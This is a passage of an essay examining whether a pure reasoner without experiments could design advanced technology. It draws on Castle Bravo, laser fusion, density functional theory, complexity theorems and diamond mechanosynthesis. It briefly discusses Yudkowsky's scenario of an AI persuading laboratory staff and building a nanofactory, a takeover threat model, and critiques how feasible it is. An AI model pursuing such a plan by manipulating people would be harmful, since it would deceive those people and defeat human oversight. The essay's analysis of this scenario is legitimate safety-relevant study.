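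It's easy to see why people believed the lithium story. Physicists really had known very little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test gave a cross section for making tritium from it that was about seven times too small, and by July a better estimate was close to the modern value. So there was a false belief, and there was a bomb with twice the expected yield, and it was natural to suppose that one had caused the other. Ord and colleagues repeated the story in 2008, in a paper about hidden mistakes in scientific arguments. (They did warn that their own paper might contain some.)

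The correction supports the case for thought, because it came from calculation, without another bomb test. But the modern programs use measurements that nobody had in 1954, and even their results haven't revealed the real cause.

The designers also understood their own uncertainty better than the legend suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, found a message from 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit for the yield. The designers didn't expect a yield that high, but they wanted the safety plans to allow for it, and the actual 15 megatons was within what they thought possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had been even more cautious in December, when he ordered aircraft to keep a distance suited to a yield above 15 megatons. He couldn't have known which part of the calculation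 was wrong, but the margin he left for error may have saved lives.

Despite the margin, fallout overexposed about 665 people on nearby islands, though Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached them even at the predicted yield.

### The National Ignition Facility

The record is much clearer for a later failure at Livermore, the laboratory that had run the Nth Country Experiment. Its National Ignition Facility, which opened in 2009, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about a centimetre long. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which heat a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. The capsule's shell vaporises and flies outwards, and the recoil drives the fuel inwards. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium, and the fast helium nuclei heat the rest of the fuel so that the reaction sustains itself, which physicists call *ignition*.

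Officials at the National Ignition Facility said in 2009 that they would achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. Their confidence came largely from simulations. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, each simulation had more than a million lines of code and used well-tested theories and data from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Physics World reports that models predicted ignition conditions at a laser energy of about 1.7 megajoules, and the laser could deliver 1.8. By the deadline, the fuel had produced at most a third of the energy needed to set off the reaction.

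Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarises what outside experts made of it that summer. They thought the laser and the measuring instruments were excellent. The trouble was that the capsules didn't behave as the simulations had predicted:

- **X-rays.** The X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than expected. To make the simulations match the experiments, physicists had to adjust the strength of the X-rays by up to 60%, without a physical explanation. A better description of the shell material later cut the adjustment to about 20%.
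- **Mixing.** Small bumps on the capsule grew as it collapsed, and cold shell material got into the hot fuel. The plan called for the capsule to implode at 370 kilometres per second, but the reaction weakened sharply above 300.
- **Shape.** The fuel didn't stay round, and there seemed to be more of it at the poles than elsewhere.

The pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required. The experts were especially worried because the simulations were also the main tool for deciding what to try next.

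Kirk Levedahl, who managed the ignition effort for the Department of Energy, told Science News that everyone knew the prediction was "an extrapolation beyond what we believed we could extrapolate to". They already had reason for doubt, because many simulations had predicted that Nova, an earlier laser built at Livermore in 1984, would reach ignition, and it never came close.

The simulations improved as experiments accumulated. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that physicists had greatly reduced the disagreement with experiment by adding effects identified since 2012. But a 2016 government review, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes, still found that the programs lacked physics needed to predict ignition confidently.

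Ignition came on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced about 3.15 megajoules from fusion. This time the predictions were good. Simulations before the shot put the chance of breaking even at slightly over 50%, according to DSIAC, a US defence research centre, and FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that a machine-learning team had also predicted success the week before. By then the physicists had more than ten years of shots to learn from. The theorists of 2009 had the same laws of physics and some of the fastest computers in the world, but without those shots they confidently predicted ignition ten years too early.

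### Would a better reasoner have noticed?

One reply is that these were human failures. A much better reasoner would make fewer mistakes, write down every assumption, and work with several models at once instead of trusting one. It could also test its methods by predicting published results before looking them up.

People have sometimes found a hidden assumption just by thinking. Ord and colleagues describe the safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven. Physicists had argued that its collisions couldn't destroy the Earth, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and the Moon and stars are still there. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. Anyone assessing the risk must be living on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and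 concluded that the risk was still tiny.

In an older example, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Its real age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm and was unknown at the time. But in 1895, a year before radioactivity was discovered, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry challenged a different assumption, that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it moves through surface rock. If the interior carries heat better than that, for example because hot material can flow, the Earth could be billions of years old. Many geophysicists now think this assumption was Kelvin's more serious mistake.

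Like the ideal reasoner, Perry needed no new measurements to show that Kelvin's figure for the Earth's age depended on an assumption nobody had checked. But he couldn't show which assumption was true. Geologists later found the age by measuring radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites.

Working with several models helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a thinker has five models, each with a one in five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 3,125. If all five share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and its failure would ruin them all, that chance is at least 5%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, uses arguments that don't all fail together. Several theories imply that any tiny black hole it made would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong,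 a separate argument still applies. Cosmic rays would have made black holes in certain dense stars too, and any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago. This second argument depends on astronomers' observations of such stars.

Mark Friedenbach, a former member of the LessWrong forum, made a more general objection in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015). Friedenbach had run a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays and came to think they relied too much on thought experiments. People who don't know what they are missing, Friedenbach wrote, "can't know when [they] might be wrong". Friedenbach argued that they should ask how uncertain their calculated probability is, and reduce that uncertainty by building and testing models. In Friedenbach's example, once people realised that an asteroid impact could be a disaster, they built telescopes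 to find the orbits of asteroids and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of.

Some readers objected that mathematicians do well without experiments, and that experimenters need theory to decide what is worth testing. Another argued that a thought experiment can legitimately change how likely a hypothesis seems. Friedenbach answered that it can reveal someone's confusion and make them less sure, but that only data should settle what they believe. Perry's criticism fits this answer. A sensible reader in 1895 would have become much less confident in Kelvin's figure, but would not yet have had good reason to adopt any particular figure of Perry's.

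People can estimate how likely they are to be wrong by looking at how often similar arguments have failed, so Friedenbach's objection is too strong if it means they can't. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. A thinker with a library could keep much better statistics, and might notice that simulations of laser fusion have a bad record. The man in the cave has no such record. But even the thinker with the library would learn only roughly how often designs like its own fail. It wouldn't learn what was wrong with this design, and would still have to fix it before anybody built it.

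A sealed-off thinker could test its methods on old data, which would help within the range the data cover. The programs at Livermore were backed by extensive old data but failed when physicists applied them to conditions that nobody had produced in a laboratory. The designer of an entirely new machine would likely face the same problem.

But the Livermore physicists had anticipated what went wrong. They knew that bumps on a capsule grow and that shell material can get into the fuel, and they had arranged the beams to keep the capsule round. They misjudged the size of these effects. Nuclear News' *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013) reports that reviewers weren't sure whether to blame the physics in the models or the way the models represented flaws in the capsules. A thinker can't deduce the flaws in a particular capsule, so somebody has to measure them. But the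 growth of those flaws follows from laws that physicists mostly know, so a thinker with unlimited computing power could in principle calculate it exactly.

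## Calculations too large to carry out

No real thinker has unlimited computing power, so knowing the laws isn't always enough. Paul Dirac, the physicist whose equation Eddington borrowed, saw this in 1929, when quantum mechanics was almost complete. He wrote that physicists knew all the laws behind chemistry. *From digital hype to analogue reality* quotes his remark that the only difficulty was that applying these laws exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble".

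### One equation for all the electrons

Much of what an engineer wants to know about a material depends on its electrons, because they hold the atoms together. They obey the Schrödinger equation, which for $N$ electrons is, in suitable units,

$$\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\nabla_i^2+\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|r_i-r_j|}+\sum_i V(r_i)\right]\Psi=E\,\Psi$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of electron $i$, and $E$ is the total energy. The first sum gives the electrons' kinetic energy, the second their repulsion from each other, and the third their attraction to the nuclei. The square of the *wavefunction* $\Psi$ gives the probability of finding the electrons in a given arrangement.

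Because of the second sum, the likely position of each electron depends on where all the others are, so a physicist can't deal with the electrons one at a time. The wavefunction needs a separate value for every arrangement of the electrons. If a computer represents space as a grid with $K$ points in each direction, one electron has $K^3$ possible positions and $N$ electrons have $K^{3N}$ arrangements.

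In a 2023 post about this kind of physics, titotal gave the example of the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt. Allowing each electron only ten positions in each direction gives $10^{84}$ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. titotal also gave a figure of about $10^{3000}$ for titanium dioxide, based on the mistaken claim that its unit cell (the block of atoms that repeats through the crystal) contains 1,000 electrons. In rutile, the most common form, the cell has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with eight each, for a total of 76. The correct figure is $10^{228}$, which is still too many numbers to store.

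Because electrons are identical, swapping two of them only changes the sign of the wavefunction, which shortens the list. For salt this leaves about $10^{63}$ values, counting both possible directions of each electron's spin. That is still trillions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A bigger computer would hardly help, because on a ten-point grid each extra electron multiplies the full list by a thousand. A machine with a thousand times the memory could manage one more electron.

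### Density functional theory

Most physicists and chemists avoid the wavefunction by using *density functional theory* (DFT), which Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham developed in the 1960s. It works with the electron density $\rho$, the average number of electrons around each point. On the same grid, the density is a list of only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Hohenberg and Kohn proved that this is still enough to find the lowest energy:

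$$E_0=\min_{\rho}\left\{\int V(r)\,\rho(r)\,dr+F[\rho]\right\}$$

$V$ is again the pull of the nuclei. $F$, the *universal functional*, is a rule that gives the rest of the energy for any density, and it is the same for every molecule and solid. A physicist who knew this rule could adjust the density until the total energy stopped falling.

Nobody has a version of $F$ that is both exact and usable. Physicists can calculate most of it accurately, but they have to approximate the rest, called the *exchange-correlation energy*. This energy comes from the way electrons avoid each other, partly because they repel and partly because two electrons with the same spin can't be in the same place. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if it lay inside a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. There are now hundreds of others. People often choose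 among them using benchmark studies or experimental results (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*), neither of which a sealed-off thinker has.

With the simpler approximations, the computing time for DFT grows as $N^3$, so twice as many electrons take eight times as long.

DFT approximates exchange and correlation, and the hundreds of competing formulas exist for that purpose. In a LessWrong thread, a commenter who runs a nanotechnology company mistakenly wrote that DFT ignores both effects altogether, but correctly noted that the simpler formulas miss the weak attraction between molecules that share no electrons. That attraction matters in many nanofactory designs, and physicists usually add a separate correction for it.

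The same commenter wrote that simulating the reactions in a nanofactory would require programs whose running time grows as $N^7$, and that nobody writes these because they could handle nothing bigger than helium. But chemists routinely use an $N^7$ method called CCSD(T) on small molecules. It first treats electrons as moving independently, then adds corrections for pairs that move together and approximate corrections for triples. Luise and colleagues have collected about 395,000 energy differences from calculations of this quality.

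### The price of a band gap

titotal's post asks how long it would take to calculate an unfamiliar material's band gap, the range of energies closed to its electrons, to within 1%. It compares LDA with a more accurate method called GW. GW works out what happens when one electron enters or leaves a crystal and the others shift to cancel part of its charge. $G$ describes how the extra electron travels, and $W$ describes the weakened repulsion. The computing time grows as $N^4$.

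titotal supposed that a computer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run LDA on 100 outer electrons, which is typical of a simple oxide with about ten atoms in its cell. If the two methods differ only in how they scale, the times are roughly as follows:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

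Immortality would let the man in the cave wait 19,000 years, but he has no computer. The one-minute calculation, the easiest in the table, takes nearly 80 trillion operations if each core does ten billion a second. At one operation a second, he would need about 2.4 million years to finish it.

The sealed-off thinker still wouldn't know the band gap to within 1%. The local density approximation (LDA) often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. The best results titotal showed from the GW approximation, published in 2006, were off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee 1% accuracy for every material with any feasible amount of computing.

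That was still true two years later. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with two of the best DFT approximations. For the 94 materials that every method could handle, the DFT approximations missed the measured gap by 0.58 and 0.82 electronvolts on average, and the most advanced version of GW missed by 0.30. Silicon's gap, for comparison, is about 1.1 electronvolts. The team used several million processor hours. They tried the three more demanding versions only on crystals with six atoms or fewer in the unit cell, and the most advanced one gave a result for 101 of these 171 materials. Most of the other calculations ran out of memory or time.

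Some of the good results were partly luck. The most advanced version gives diamond a gap of 5.64 electronvolts, within 3% of the measured 5.5. But the calculation leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 electronvolts. It comes out nearly right because another error of about the same size has the opposite effect. For a similar reason, the version of GW that needs the least computation works better when it starts from LDA than from a newer approximation. A thinker with no measurements might know that these errors existed, but would find it hard to tell how well they cancelled.

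The same calculations also helped identify some likely experimental errors. One experiment had measured the gap of barium oxide as 4.8 electronvolts, but Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07. They then found two older measurements, of 4.10 and 4.04, and evidence that the surface of the newer sample had reacted with carbon dioxide. They trusted the calculation enough to question the measurement because the method had agreed with experiment for many other materials.

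### Learning from solved cases

Approximations have kept improving. In 2025 Luise and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Skala, a neural network that replaces the exchange-correlation formula. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences. Its overall error on a standard set of 55 chemistry tests is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, and its computing time still grows only as $N^3$. The best established approximation in their comparison has an error of 3.2 and belongs to a class that is several times slower.

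Chemists usually aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, enough to change the rate nearly twentyfold. This hardly matters if the desired reaction is a million times faster than the unwanted one, but it could ruin a design where the two rates are close.

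Skala works best for molecules made of common light elements. Its training data contain little about metals such as iron, and Luise and colleagues say that accurate data are still hard to generate at scale for systems whose electrons interact especially strongly. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends Skala from single molecules to solids and liquids.

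Skala supports the case for pure calculation. Nearly all its reference data came from solving the equations accurately for small systems, and the network extrapolates from them to larger ones. A thinker with a library and enough computing power could do the same without a laboratory. Chemists trust the reference calculations partly because they have compared such methods with experiments, but a library would contain those comparisons too.

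Other researchers have gone back to the wavefunction and stored it in a neural network instead of a list. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025) introduces one such network, Orbformer, which its developers trained on 22,000 molecular structures without giving it the correct energies. They relied on the *variational principle*, a theorem that no wavefunction can have an energy below the true minimum, so the lower of two energies is always closer to the true value. *Benchmarking Simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences* (2025) reports that Orbformer's errors for breaking chemical bonds are below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. But these networks need a lot of time and memory, which limits their use on larger systems, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026).

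With the variational principle, a sealed-off thinker can tell which of two approximations is better without an experiment, but not how far the better one is from the truth.

### How hard the universal functional is

*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) gives strong grounds for thinking that nobody will ever find an exact formula for $F$ that a computer can evaluate quickly.

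Their theorem uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if an ordinary computer can at least check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a very large sudoku. QMA is the quantum version of NP. A quantum computer can check a proposed solution to a QMA problem quickly, but may not be able to find one quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that QMA contains many problems that aren't in P.

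Schuch and Verstraete proved that computing $F$ is *QMA-hard* if the error has to shrink as a power of $1/N$ when the number of electrons grows. In other words, a fast method for computing $F$ that accurately would lead to a fast method for every problem in QMA. The proof has three parts:

1. They took a simple model of electrons that hop around a square grid, with a magnetic field that one can set separately at each point. They showed that someone could encode any QMA problem in these fields and read the answer from the electrons' lowest energy.
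2. They showed that real electrons behave like the model if the surrounding forces have the right pattern.
3. If somebody had $F$, finding the lowest energy would be like finding the bottom of a smooth bowl, which computers can do quickly.

The theorem covers quantum computers too. About 280 quantum bits could hold the salt wavefunction on the ten-point grid, since $2^{280}$ is about $2\times10^{84}$. But the machine would also have to find the wavefunction with the lowest energy, and that step is hard in the worst case.

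*Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) notes that Schuch and Verstraete needed a separate magnetic field at each site, and proves a similar result for electrons described by a fixed set of mathematical functions. In *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013), Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete showed that DFT calculations are NP-complete in the worst case, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, even after an approximation removes the interactions between electrons.

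DFT is still useful, as Schuch and Verstraete said. A fixed accuracy is often good enough for chemists, who don't usually need the error to keep shrinking as molecules get bigger. But the theorem counts against the claim that a clever enough mind could find a fast, exact method for every molecule.

### A question no algorithm can settle

A stronger kind of theorem applies even to a thinker with endless time. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf studied a square grid of identical quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, following the same rule everywhere. The *spectral gap* is the difference between the lowest energy the system can have and the next lowest. It differs from the band gap, which concerns electrons entering and leaving a crystal. As the grid grows without limit, the spectral gap may stay above some fixed size or close,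 leaving a continuous range of energies.

They proved that no algorithm can always determine from the rule whether the gap stays open or closes, even if the gap is guaranteed either to be at least 1 or to close completely. In the proof, the rule encodes a computer program, and the gap stays open if the program eventually stops and closes if it runs forever. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Even an immortal thinker could run a program for a billion years without learning that it would never stop.

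The theorem applies to an infinitely large grid. A thinker with enough time could calculate the gap for any finite grid. But in some of these models the gap appears to be closing as the grid grows, then suddenly opens at a size that nobody can compute in advance. Calculating the gap for larger and larger grids therefore can't replace a proof.

Cubitt and colleagues called their models highly artificial and didn't know whether the result would survive small changes to them. For a later version, in which the particles form a line, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) proved in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that adding a suitable term to each particle's energy, as weak as one likes, makes the question decidable again. The undecidability theorem also doesn't apply to machines of finite size, so although it limits what an immortal could know about idealised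 physics, it probably doesn't limit what he could build.

### Equations with unforeseen consequences

In 2000 the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that Schrödinger's equation with electrical forces is, for practical purposes, the Theory of Everything for the everyday world. They also argued that it doesn't deserve that name, because people can't deduce most of the everyday world from it. They wrote that no existing or future computer could solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. That limit is too pessimistic if one only wants an accurate energy, since the approximation method CCSD(T) can calculate one for benzene, which has 42 electrons.

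Laughlin and Pines also argued that running a perfect computer, one that could follow all $10^{23}$ or so particles in a lump of matter, would be much like doing an experiment on the lump, and somebody would still have to know what to look for in the output.

The history of superconductors suggests that knowing the basic equations is not enough to predict how materials behave. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. Physicists had the Schrödinger equation from 1926 and knew what they were trying to explain, but they had no satisfactory explanation until 1957. In 1986 experimenters found ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures, which theorists hadn't predicted. An immortal who worked through one material after another might have come across both effects, but only by calculating the right property of the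 right material, and in 1986 nobody had a theory that pointed to those ceramics.

### Avoiding the worst case

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, including one by the author Ramez Naam. Naam observed that computational chemistry is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Gwern answers that hardness theorems usually concern methods that must give the exact answer in every case, including the worst. People with a practical problem can accept an approximate answer, use a method that nearly always works, take advantage of special features of their case, or change the problem.

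Gwern's best example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best route. But by 2007 people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. titotal's post mentions a fast method that guarantees a route within 50%, which makes the problem sound much harder than it usually is in practice. Protein structure prediction is another hard problem that programs now often solve, using a great many measured structures.

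Gwern is right about the theorems, but approximate answers are easier to check in the travelling salesman problem than in chemistry. Anyone can add up the length of a route, and mathematicians can also calculate a length that no route can beat, so they know how far a route could be from the shortest. For electrons, the variational principle gives an upper limit on the true energy, but for most molecules nobody has an equally tight lower limit.

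*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar objection to titotal directly, arguing that a general problem may have no efficient solution while the one case that matters has an easy one. titotal had divided Yudkowsky's nanofactory scenario into five modelling tasks, from persuading the laboratory staff to predicting the physiology of everyone on Earth, and argued that if one of them was incomputable, so was the whole plan. Part of the trouble is that titotal used "computable" to mean that someone could carry out a step in the first few tries with almost no experiments, which is different from what computer scientists mean. titotal admitted to not knowing the complexity of any of the five tasks, and guessed that the persuasion would be easy and the protein nanofactory probably wouldn't be computable. No theorem supports these guesses, though they may be right.

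In the comments, the post's author added that people design engines and computer chips without trying every one of the enormous number of possible combinations of parts. This is a fair point about searching, but engineers have also built many engines that didn't work. A designer can avoid many hard calculations by choosing parts whose behavior is easy to predict. The designer also doesn't need to solve the Schrödinger equation for a whole machine, since chemists often apply quantum mechanics only where bonds form or break and treat the rest more like balls joined by springs.

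### Experiments as saved computation

Some people conclude more generally that experiments are necessary for finding the laws of physics, but afterwards only save computation, though often a vast amount of it. In a LessWrong discussion, for example, one commenter asked what it even means to need an experiment if the best known laws fit on a postcard.

Band gaps are easier to measure than to calculate. A physicist can measure the gap of a good crystal in an afternoon by shining light of different colours on it and seeing which ones it absorbs. This requires no computing to solve the equation, because the crystal's electrons already follow it exactly. Calculating the gap from theory takes hours or years of processor time and gives a less reliable answer.

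If a calculation would take more memory than the universe could provide, an experiment is the only way to get the answer, so calling it a saving wrongly makes it sound optional. The view also leaves out facts that the laws of physics don't fix, such as the name of titotal's cat. Another commenter pointed out that somebody could know every law of physics and still not know what a dog is.

### Endless time and finite memory

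The man in the cave faces the difficulty of calculation only once he has a library, because without one he doesn't know the Schrödinger equation. If he also had endless time and unlimited memory, the numbers in this section would not stop him, since $10^{84}$ and $10^{228}$ are finite. He could calculate the energy of any arrangement of atoms as precisely as he liked and compare every possible design up to a given size, but he would still need to know what materials the builders would use.

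Endless time doesn't remove the difficulty if the thinker's brain is finite. A mind with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must start repeating itself within $2^m$ steps.

With enough time, the thinker can make do with less memory. He can add up $10^{84}$ numbers without storing them all if he can work out each one when he comes to it. He needs to store only the running total and an 84-digit count of how many he has added. Complexity theorists have shown that similar methods can find the lowest energy of $N$ particles using memory that grows only as a power of $N$, although the calculation takes extremely long. An immortal thinker with a large supply of notebooks might therefore be able to do the calculation for salt.

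He would still run out of notebooks if the machine were big enough. One of the building blocks in Phoenix's nanofactory is about 200 nanometres across and would contain more than a billion atoms if it were solid diamond. Writing down one arrangement of its electrons would take about 25 billion digits on the ten-point grid, and that grid is far too coarse to be useful. For comparison, people have recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory. Gwern imagines that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might in some sense come to understand human civilisation. But the understanding would be in the notebooks, and it isn't clear how the ant would know what to do with them.

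Extra time helps less with more accurate methods. A thinker who can wait a thousand times longer can handle ten times as many electrons with an $N^3$ method, but only 2.7 times as many with CCSD(T). An AI in a data centre has far more memory than the man and calculates far faster, but it can't wait 19,000 years for an answer.

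## Theory and laboratory in the attempt to build a nanofactory

For more than thirty years, nanofactories existed almost entirely in calculations. People designed motors for them and worked out their chemistry, but hardly anyone could test a single step. Few engineers have come closer to designing a machine by thought alone, although these designers could draw on the existing scientific literature.

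### Drexler's *Nanosystems*

K. Eric Drexler started from living cells. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), he pointed out in his first paper on the subject, in 1981, that some proteins already work as motors, pumps, cables and conveyor belts. He argued that if people learned to design proteins, they could use protein machines to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials that don't need water.

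His book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, is mostly about those tougher machines. In it, Drexler used standard physics to analyse bearings, gears, computers, manipulator arms and whole factories. One electric motor in the book, which nobody has built, would turn 48 billion times a minute. Works in Progress calculates that 700 billion of these motors, enough to power a fast electric car, would take up less room than twelve grains of sand.

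Drexler favoured diamond because it is so stiff. Heat makes every part of a machine tremble. If a spring of stiffness $k_s$ holds the end of a tool in place, the end strays in each direction by a typical distance of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k_BT}{k_s}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre gives 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that whole distance, so the tool would often touch the wrong atom. Living cells get by with floppy parts, but they rely on random collisions and constantly repair their mistakes.

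### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that no machine could build things atom by atom. His "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would need a finger on each of the dozen or so atoms in a chemical reaction to control it. Fingers are made of atoms too, so that many wouldn't fit in the reaction's space, which is about a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom tends to bond to whatever is holding it, so the machine often couldn't put it down.

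Drexler answered in open letters and then in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. In his scheme, a machine holds a reactive molecule by one end and brings the other end to the chosen spot, while the surrounding atoms are held in place by their own bonds. Enzymes already guide reactions without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins.

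Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials like steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the way one wants, he said, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Drexler thought that controlling where molecules are could mostly determine how they react, since in a vacuum a reactive molecule touches only what the machine brings it to.

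Smalley's argument about fat fingers was weak even then. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had carried a molecule of carbon monoxide to an iron atom and bonded the two with a pulse of voltage. They used a single finger, the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which maps a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp point. In 2003 a Japanese team pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by pressing with a tip, without using voltage.

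Smalley's argument about sticky fingers was much better. When a tool pulls away from a surface, the atom it was carrying stays with one or the other, depending on which bond breaks first. That varies with the tool and the surface, so neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle the question with a general argument, and somebody had to calculate particular cases or test them by experiment.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered the question in a review for Congress. The Nanofactory Collaboration's website quotes the committee's conclusions. The committee found it hard to predict reliably which reactions such a factory could carry out, how often it would make mistakes, or how fast and efficient it would be. Theorists had calculated efficiencies, but the committee "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support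 predictions about manufacturing. It recommended experiments to provide "ground truth for abstract models" and, unlike Smalley, did not call the idea impossible.

### Putting down two carbon atoms

By then, theorists had studied one step of the chemistry closely. In 2003 Merkle and Freitas, in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, proposed a tool for adding two carbon atoms at a time to a growing diamond. The tool is a tiny cage of carbon and hydrogen with its atoms arranged much as in diamond. Two germanium or silicon atoms replace carbon atoms at its tip and hold the carbon pair to be delivered. Carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon, so the pair should come off more easily.

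A machine lowers the tool towards a diamond surface stripped of its usual hydrogen coating. The carbon pair bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool, and should stay behind when the machine pulls the tool away. titotal, who wrote a long essay on this research in 2023, compares the process to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away.

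In 2004 David Mann and three co-authors, including Merkle and Freitas, used DFT to calculate what would happen. Freitas's patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, reproduces their results. The table gives energies in electronvolts, and the third row is calculated from their other figures.

| | Germanium tool | Silicon tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the pair bonds to the surface | 3.69 | 3.53 |
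| Energy needed to pull away and take the pair back | 3.69 | 3.53 |
| Energy needed to pull away and leave the pair behind | 4.35 | 5.38 |
| Simulated attempts that left the pair behind | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The tool therefore has to overcome an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts to release the carbon. titotal estimated that a machine could supply this energy easily enough by pulling. But pulling the carbon back off the surface takes less energy, and the simulated tools usually did that instead. Mann and colleagues concluded that their tools were better at removing carbon than at placing it.

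With only five attempts per tool, the simulations barely distinguish the two tools. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 62%, and none in five with a rate of up to 43%. Each simulation also covered only a trillionth of a second. Moving a tool a few tenths of a nanometre in that time requires pulling it at hundreds of metres per second, billions of times faster than a microscope moves its tip.

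The one success needs explaining too. If the atoms had time to settle into equilibrium at room temperature, the germanium tool would keep its carbon by odds of about

$$e^{0.66/0.026}\approx10^{11}$$

to one. (0.66 is the difference between the two ways of pulling away, and 0.026 is the thermal energy at room temperature, both in electronvolts.) Mann and colleagues pointed out that the simulated atoms had about 17 electronvolts of internal energy, far more than the extra cost of leaving the pair behind. But that energy is spread over the whole structure, and only a little of it is in the right bonds at any moment. titotal would have asked the authors to say more about it.

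The same calculations revealed other difficulties. If two loaded tools touched, one would soon strip hydrogen from the other, so from the moment chemists made the tools, they would have to keep them apart. At room temperature the carbon pair on the germanium tool would stray by up to about 0.05 nanometres, which the patent describes as only marginally accurate enough. After each use, somebody would have to reload the tool with acetylene and use another kind of tool to remove two hydrogen atoms from it.

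### The calculation that reversed the result

Two years later, Jingping Peng, Merkle, Freitas and three others published *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, which reached the opposite conclusion about the germanium tool. In the new simulations, this tool left the carbon pair on the diamond at room temperature. The silicon tool also worked, but only at about 80 degrees above absolute zero. The team also simulated placing a second pair near the first, and then a third in the gap between them. The tool could miss its target by 0.05 nanometres in one direction and 0.1 in the other and still place a single pair correctly.

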